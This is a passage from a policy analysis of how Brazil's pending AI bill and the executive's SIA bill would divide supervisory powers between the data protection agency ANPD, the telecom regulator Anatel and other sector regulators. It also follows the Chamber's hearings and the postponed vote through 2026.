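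The drafts also left the risk level of credit scoring unclear. Senator Carlos Viana had proposed removing it from the high-risk category. Gomes refused, writing that it undeniably had significant consequences for the people affected. But the high-risk list in his mid-2024 text did not mention credit. The nearest entry covered decisions about access to private or public services considered essential. A mobile connection might qualify, but it is less clear that a new phone bought on credit would. This matters for Anatel because article 16 lets sectoral authorities list high-risk uses only within the purposes set by article 14.

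ANPD would keep its powers under the LGPD whatever happens under the AI law, so both agencies could have authority over the same credit refusal. Ideally, they would agree in advance which of them leads such cases. Article 46 allows these agreements but does not require them.

### General rules against sector rules

The division of labour depends on the difference between general and specific rules, which the bill does not define. Palma considers ANPD's power to issue general rules practically unlimited as drafted. ANPD could read it so broadly that it fully regulated some subjects, leaving nothing for Anatel or the Central Bank to decide. She would limit the power to cases set out in law, the exercise of people's rights, safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies, and the running of the SIA.

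Article 16 supports the opposite worry. If sector rules prevail on technical matters, a regulator could present a generous exception for its industry as a technical choice. The mid-2024 text let sectoral authorities relax or waive obligations only if they followed the competent authority's general rules, but the corresponding clause in Article 18 of the approved text omits that condition. A regulator too close to its companies could then excuse them from those obligations. On this view, ANPD needs a broad power to make general rules so that people have the same basic protection in every industry.

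The most sensible reading reconciles the two provisions, though it does not resolve every conflict. Article 48 requires sectoral authorities to follow the general rules, while the priority in article 16 covers only technical and specific aspects of AI in a regulated market. Under this reading, ANPD would decide how quickly a company must explain a decision to a customer, which article 7 expressly assigns to it, and Anatel would decide which network functions are risky enough to need extra controls.

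Impact assessments show how hard it is to separate ANPD's role from that of the sectoral authorities, even on paper. Article 25 requires ANPD to set general criteria for the assessments and how often companies must update them. The next paragraph of the same article requires the sectoral authority to regulate both. Palma lists the first provision among ANPD's exclusive powers and the second among the sectoral authorities'. Article 26 then assigns ANPD, in collaboration with the other SIA members, the task of setting general parameters on frequency. If ANPD required an update every year and Anatel every three years, an operator could find support in the bill for either schedule.

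Sandboxes create another problem, because ANPD and the sectoral authorities can each set up their own, with their own rules. Palma fears that companies will choose whichever regulator offers the easiest terms. She suggests leaving most sandboxes to the sectoral authorities and using ANPD's mainly for high-risk systems, systems used across industries, and cases with no sector regulator.

Under the mid-2024 text, a federal mediation and conciliation chamber would resolve disputes between regulators. The coordination mechanisms that Palma finds in the approved text do not include this procedure, and she proposes bringing it back. Before a dispute reached the chamber, either side could file an appeal that suspended the other's rule. Anatel could appeal if an ANPD rule was not really general or burdened operators for no benefit, and ANPD could appeal if a sector rule contradicted its own. The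 drawback is that a regulator could delay a rule it disliked simply by appealing. Palma's other proposals would catch conflicts sooner. ANPD would publish a single calendar of all planned AI rules, the other regulators could comment on each draft, and two agencies with a shared problem could write one rule together.

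## The Chamber review and Anatel's position since 2025

The AI bill reached the Chamber in March 2025 with ANPD already named as coordinator. The Chamber gave it to a special committee chaired by Deputy Luísa Canziani, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to a review by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Who should supervise AI was still unsettled. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) spent about twenty pages on the SIA in a separate set of drafting proposals for the committee's advisers.

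### What Anatel asked the deputies for

Alexandre Freire, one of the five members of Anatel's board, testified for Anatel on 16 September 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes, legislative consultants to the Chamber, summarised the hearing for the committee in *Informação Técnica*.

Freire first praised the bill's ethical principles, its special rules for high-risk systems and its application to the public sector. He also liked the SIA, because he thought it would stop several authorities from claiming the same work. But he wanted a law based on principles, as his colleague Balbino had in 2023, and warned that a detailed one would become outdated as quickly as the European model had. He added that the text took no account of the national cybersecurity policy or the government's AI investment plan.

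His main complaint was that the bill did not make clear what the body above the sector regulators would do. He gave the example of data centres, which concern Anatel, the electricity regulator Aneel and the water agency ANA, and argued that none of the three could regulate them alone.

When the speakers replied to the deputies, Freire went further and urged them to remove the idea of a single supervisory authority. He said enforcement depends on timing, and only the sector agency knows when to act. When a problem spans sectors, the law on regulatory agencies already lets two or more agencies issue joint rules. He also asked for an objective definition of the coordinating body's powers, so he seems to have expected some such body to remain.

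Freire did not ask the deputies to replace ANPD with Anatel, and his data-centre example would also count against making Anatel the sole regulator. His criticism of a "single" authority overstated how far the Senate text centralises power, since it already lets sectoral authorities write rules and punish violations. His request for defined powers was better founded, because the Senate text does not set the limits of ANPD's general rules. Joint rules are a weaker solution because they require both agencies to be willing and do not help with products that no agency regulates.

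### Who would be in charge

Other speakers at the hearing also wanted more power for the sector regulators. Hermano Tercius, the telecommunications secretary at the Ministry of Communications, asked for a clearer text in which those regulators would prevail over the coordinating agency on specific points.

Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI, wanted to take away most of ANPD's role. She read the bill as making ANPD much more than a coordinator, because ANPD would decide on matters such as risk classification, impact assessments and certification, which all require knowledge of the industry concerned. She proposed that ministries regulate the industries without a regulator, and that SIA members elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years.

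Ribeiro doubted that the coordinator would have enough force to deal with grey areas between agencies, and said the law had to be clear about "quem manda" (who is in charge). He suggested a deliberative council in which the agencies would take turns.

Rotation would have given Anatel a chance to coordinate the system, which the Senate text does not allow. The summary includes no request from Freire to take a turn as coordinator. Rotation also conflicts with Ribeiro's own concern, because a coordinator that changed every two years would struggle to keep general rules consistent, and a company that disliked one agency's approach could wait for the next.

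### The operators' position

The operators' association, Conexis Brasil Digital, testified at the same hearing. Its president, Marcos Ferrari, praised Anatel for simplifying its rules but did not campaign for it to lead. He wanted less of the AI law to apply to telecommunications in the first place. Ferrari (2025), in *Ponderações quanto aos impactos no setor de telecomunicações*, the slides for his testimony, proposed several changes to the Senate text:

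- **Scope.** The bill exempts AI used in services that do no more than provide infrastructure for storing and carrying AI data. Conexis wanted to loosen that limit so that the exemption covered telecommunications networks. It also wanted to exempt systems that use only a company's internal operational data.
- **High-risk systems.** The list would cover safety devices in road traffic, water and electricity, and no other critical infrastructure.
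- **Cutting off customers.** A system that decides on access to an essential service would not count as high-risk where the law allows the company to suspend that service, for example over unpaid bills.
- **Impact assessments.** Operators would not have to update them periodically. A regulator could ask for a new one if a change in the system created a concrete risk to fundamental rights.

Under the first two changes, an AI system that routes traffic through a mobile network would no longer count as high-risk and would probably fall outside the AI bill altogether. Anatel would keep its powers under the 1997 law but lose much of what the bill offers it. Its interests on this point therefore differed from those of the companies it regulates.

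Ferrari argued that a network can be critical infrastructure without every AI system in it being high-risk. That is reasonable, since a failure in a submarine cable matters far more than one in a local link. He gave the example of AI redirecting traffic when the network fails or demand is high, for instance during surgery, which he said improves the network without affecting fundamental rights. But redirecting the traffic wrongly may harm the patient, so the example better supports letting Anatel judge network systems one type at a time than exempting them all.

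The slides also called for enforcement against applications outside any regulated market. The Senate text would give that job to ANPD, so the operators had some reason to want an effective ANPD, if only to supervise the online companies that use their networks.

### The executive's bill on the SIA

In December 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA, numbered 6237/2025 according to MLex's *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*. Because the bill comes from the president, it avoids the constitutional objection to the senator's bill. Its text, which IAB reproduces with the ministers' explanatory memorandum, keeps ANPD as the designated authority and residual regulator.

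It also places a new body, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), above the regulators. The council would consist of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of ANPD, so Anatel would have no seat. It would approve strategic guidelines for ANPD and the sectoral authorities to carry out, and set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities' powers. It would have to consult the members of the SIA first, but their advice would not be binding.

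The bill does not mention Anatel. The executive would decide in a later act which sectoral authorities belong to the SIA. Leaving Anatel out would be strange, because the memorandum says that existing sector regulators receive the power to regulate AI in their own fields. Still, its membership would depend on that act, whereas the Senate text includes any federal regulator that fits a definition.

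In everyday supervision, however, the executive's bill is better for Anatel than the Senate text:

| | Senate text | Executive's bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can order a system's reclassification?** | ANPD, in collaboration with the sectoral authorities. | The sectoral authority in its industry. ANPD where there is none. |
| **Can ANPD audit a telecom operator's high-risk system?** | Yes. | Only Anatel has that express power, if telecommunications law covers the system. |
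| **Who decides how often operators update impact assessments?** | Both agencies, in conflicting clauses. | Anatel, for high-risk systems in its sector. |
| **What is CRIA?** | A permanent council of regulators and civil society. | An advisory committee of civil society and business. |
| **Who takes part in international AI debates?** | ANPD represents Brazil. | ANPD and the sectoral authorities, each within its remit and under the Foreign Ministry. |

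ANPD would still write binding general rules, standardise the procedure for adding high-risk uses and publish the combined list. But it could no longer overturn Anatel's classifications of individual systems. Anatel could also take part in ITU debates on AI without intruding on a role reserved for ANPD.

Both agencies would give up some independence in exchange for this clarity. Anatel could waive obligations for operators only in line with the council's guidelines, and the council could require either agency to open a review of the high-risk uses. The ministers on the council would therefore guide the regulators that supervise the government's own AI, which is the kind of pressure ANPD warned against in 2024.

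The regulators would also lose CRIA as a place to settle their differences. The bill instead provides for agreements with ANPD and joint investigations, but it has no procedure for disputes. One could easily arise under Article 8, which lets each sectoral authority, and ANPD as residual regulator, designate general-purpose models as having "material relevance". The same model may serve customers of a bank, a telecom operator and a shop, and the bill does not specify which agency would designate it.

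The executive's bill organises the regulators but leaves the initial list of high-risk uses and most of AI companies' duties to the AI bill. Congress therefore has to reconcile the two bills, which define CRIA differently and give ANPD different powers. Ribeiro could write the executive's clauses into his own text, or the Chamber could pass the bills as separate laws. The choice depends partly on his report, which he had not finished by June 2026.

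### The postponed vote

At the start of that month, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, still wanted the special committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of June, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still preparing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026) wrote in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate before going ahead.

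The bill started in the Senate, so if the deputies change it, it goes back to the senators, who can reject the changes. The Senate gave ANPD the coordinating role, and a Chamber text that took it away would need the Senate's consent.

The wait for the elections left companies without an AI law, while the electoral court's strict rules on AI for the 2026 campaign applied immediately, as Startupi pointed out in July. According to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026), Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a bill on incentives for data centres but refused to add the incentives to the AI bill. He was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as following the subject during his election campaign.

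On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No committee report or vote had been announced by early December. The Senate's text of December 2024 remains the only version either house has approved, and neither ANPD nor Anatel has any powers under it yet.

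### ANPD's growing role outside the bill

ANPD gained status and took on more work while the bill was pending. In their summary of the September 2025 hearing, the consultants still called it an authority. By 29 November, when the first minister signed the memorandum for the SIA bill, ANPD had become an agency. The change narrowed the gap in independence that Wimmer had conceded in 2023.

ANPD's new duties under the ECA Digital come from Law 15.211 of 17 September 2025. The executive's SIA bill expressly preserves these duties alongside the LGPD, so ANPD would have to administer three large bodies of rules at once if Congress passed the AI legislation.

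The ANPD still needed some outside expertise in July 2026, when it was selecting consultants through five calls to write technical reports on AI, the protection of children, digital advertising and data processing on platforms, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD seleciona consultores para estudos sobre IA e ECA Digital* (2026). Its planned AI centre should build more lasting expertise. Lobato reported that Lucas Anjos, the ANPD's superintendent for technological innovation, said AI was already among the main concerns of the agency's enforcement and rule-making staff.

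By September 2026, though, technology companies feared that other parts of the government would weaken ANPD's role in regulating large platforms. Costa (2026) reports in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* that a new Ministry of Justice initiative had strengthened that fear. The dispute was more about platforms than AI, and ANPD's rival was the ministry, not Anatel.

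Congress may also give part of the regulation of platforms to the competition authority, Cade. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber approved PL 4675/2025, a government bill on competition in digital markets, and sent it to the Senate. A new department in Cade would investigate cases and Cade's tribunal would decide them, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. PL 2768/2022 would have had Anatel regulate platforms instead.

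### Anatel's AI work and its new ambition

Anatel's slides for an engineering hackathon on 9 October 2025 list areas in which the agency's digital work was expanding. One entry is "Inteligência Artificial (ANPD)", and the entry for digital platforms has ANPD and Cade in brackets (Anatel, 2025). Anatel most likely expected to work on AI with ANPD leading the field, but the three-word entry could just mean that the two agencies share the subject. The slides are also weak evidence of the board's policy because they were for a talk at a technical college.

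Anatel's own work on AI has stayed within telecommunications. It first asked the industry about AI in 2024, later completed a regulatory impact analysis, the study an agency makes before it decides how to regulate, and adopted an approach based on principles. In July 2026 Edson Holanda, the board member in charge of the matter, asked Anatel's staff to collect new evidence from operators, internet providers, academics and consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Anatel abre nova tomada de subsídios sobre IA nas telecomunicações* (2026). Holanda said that generative AI had been at an early stage in 2024 and was now talking to customers. He wanted to know how the principles, which already applied, worked in practice and whether they were still enough.

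Anatel has thus begun to supervise operators' use of AI without waiting for Congress. It will probably continue to work on AI, since its proposed regulatory agenda for 2027–2028 includes the subject among 32 items, along with cybersecurity, fixed-telephone rules and the sharing of utility poles, according to *Agenda 2027-2028 da Anatel tem IA, cibersegurança e revisão do STFC* (Bucco, 2026). The agency was due to put the proposal out to public consultation.

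In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anatel openly wants to lead. Gustavo Borges, its executive superintendent, argued in June 2026 that its regulatory structure, national reach and experience in telecommunications qualified it to coordinate national policy (Bucco, 2026, *Anatel explica por que quer coordenar a cibersegurança do país*). Baigorri made much the same case in 2023 for Anatel to supervise platforms. Cybersecurity suits Anatel better than platform supervision, because protecting networks is already part of a telecommunications regulator's work.

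Baigorri still headed Anatel in September 2025, when Freire testified, according to the agency's *Plano de Gestão Tático 2025-2026* (2025), so a change of president does not explain its more modest position on AI. Freire had an open invitation to ask for the coordinating role, before a rapporteur who was himself unsure about the Senate's model, but he instead asked for protection from a coordinator. Together with Anatel's narrow programme of AI work, this suggests that the agency has accepted a sector role and is trying to keep ANPD out of its sector.

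The cybersecurity bid could still give Anatel some influence over AI in other industries. The executive's SIA bill lists systemic risk to cybersecurity among the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, and regulators applying that criterion would have reason to consult whoever coordinated cybersecurity policy.
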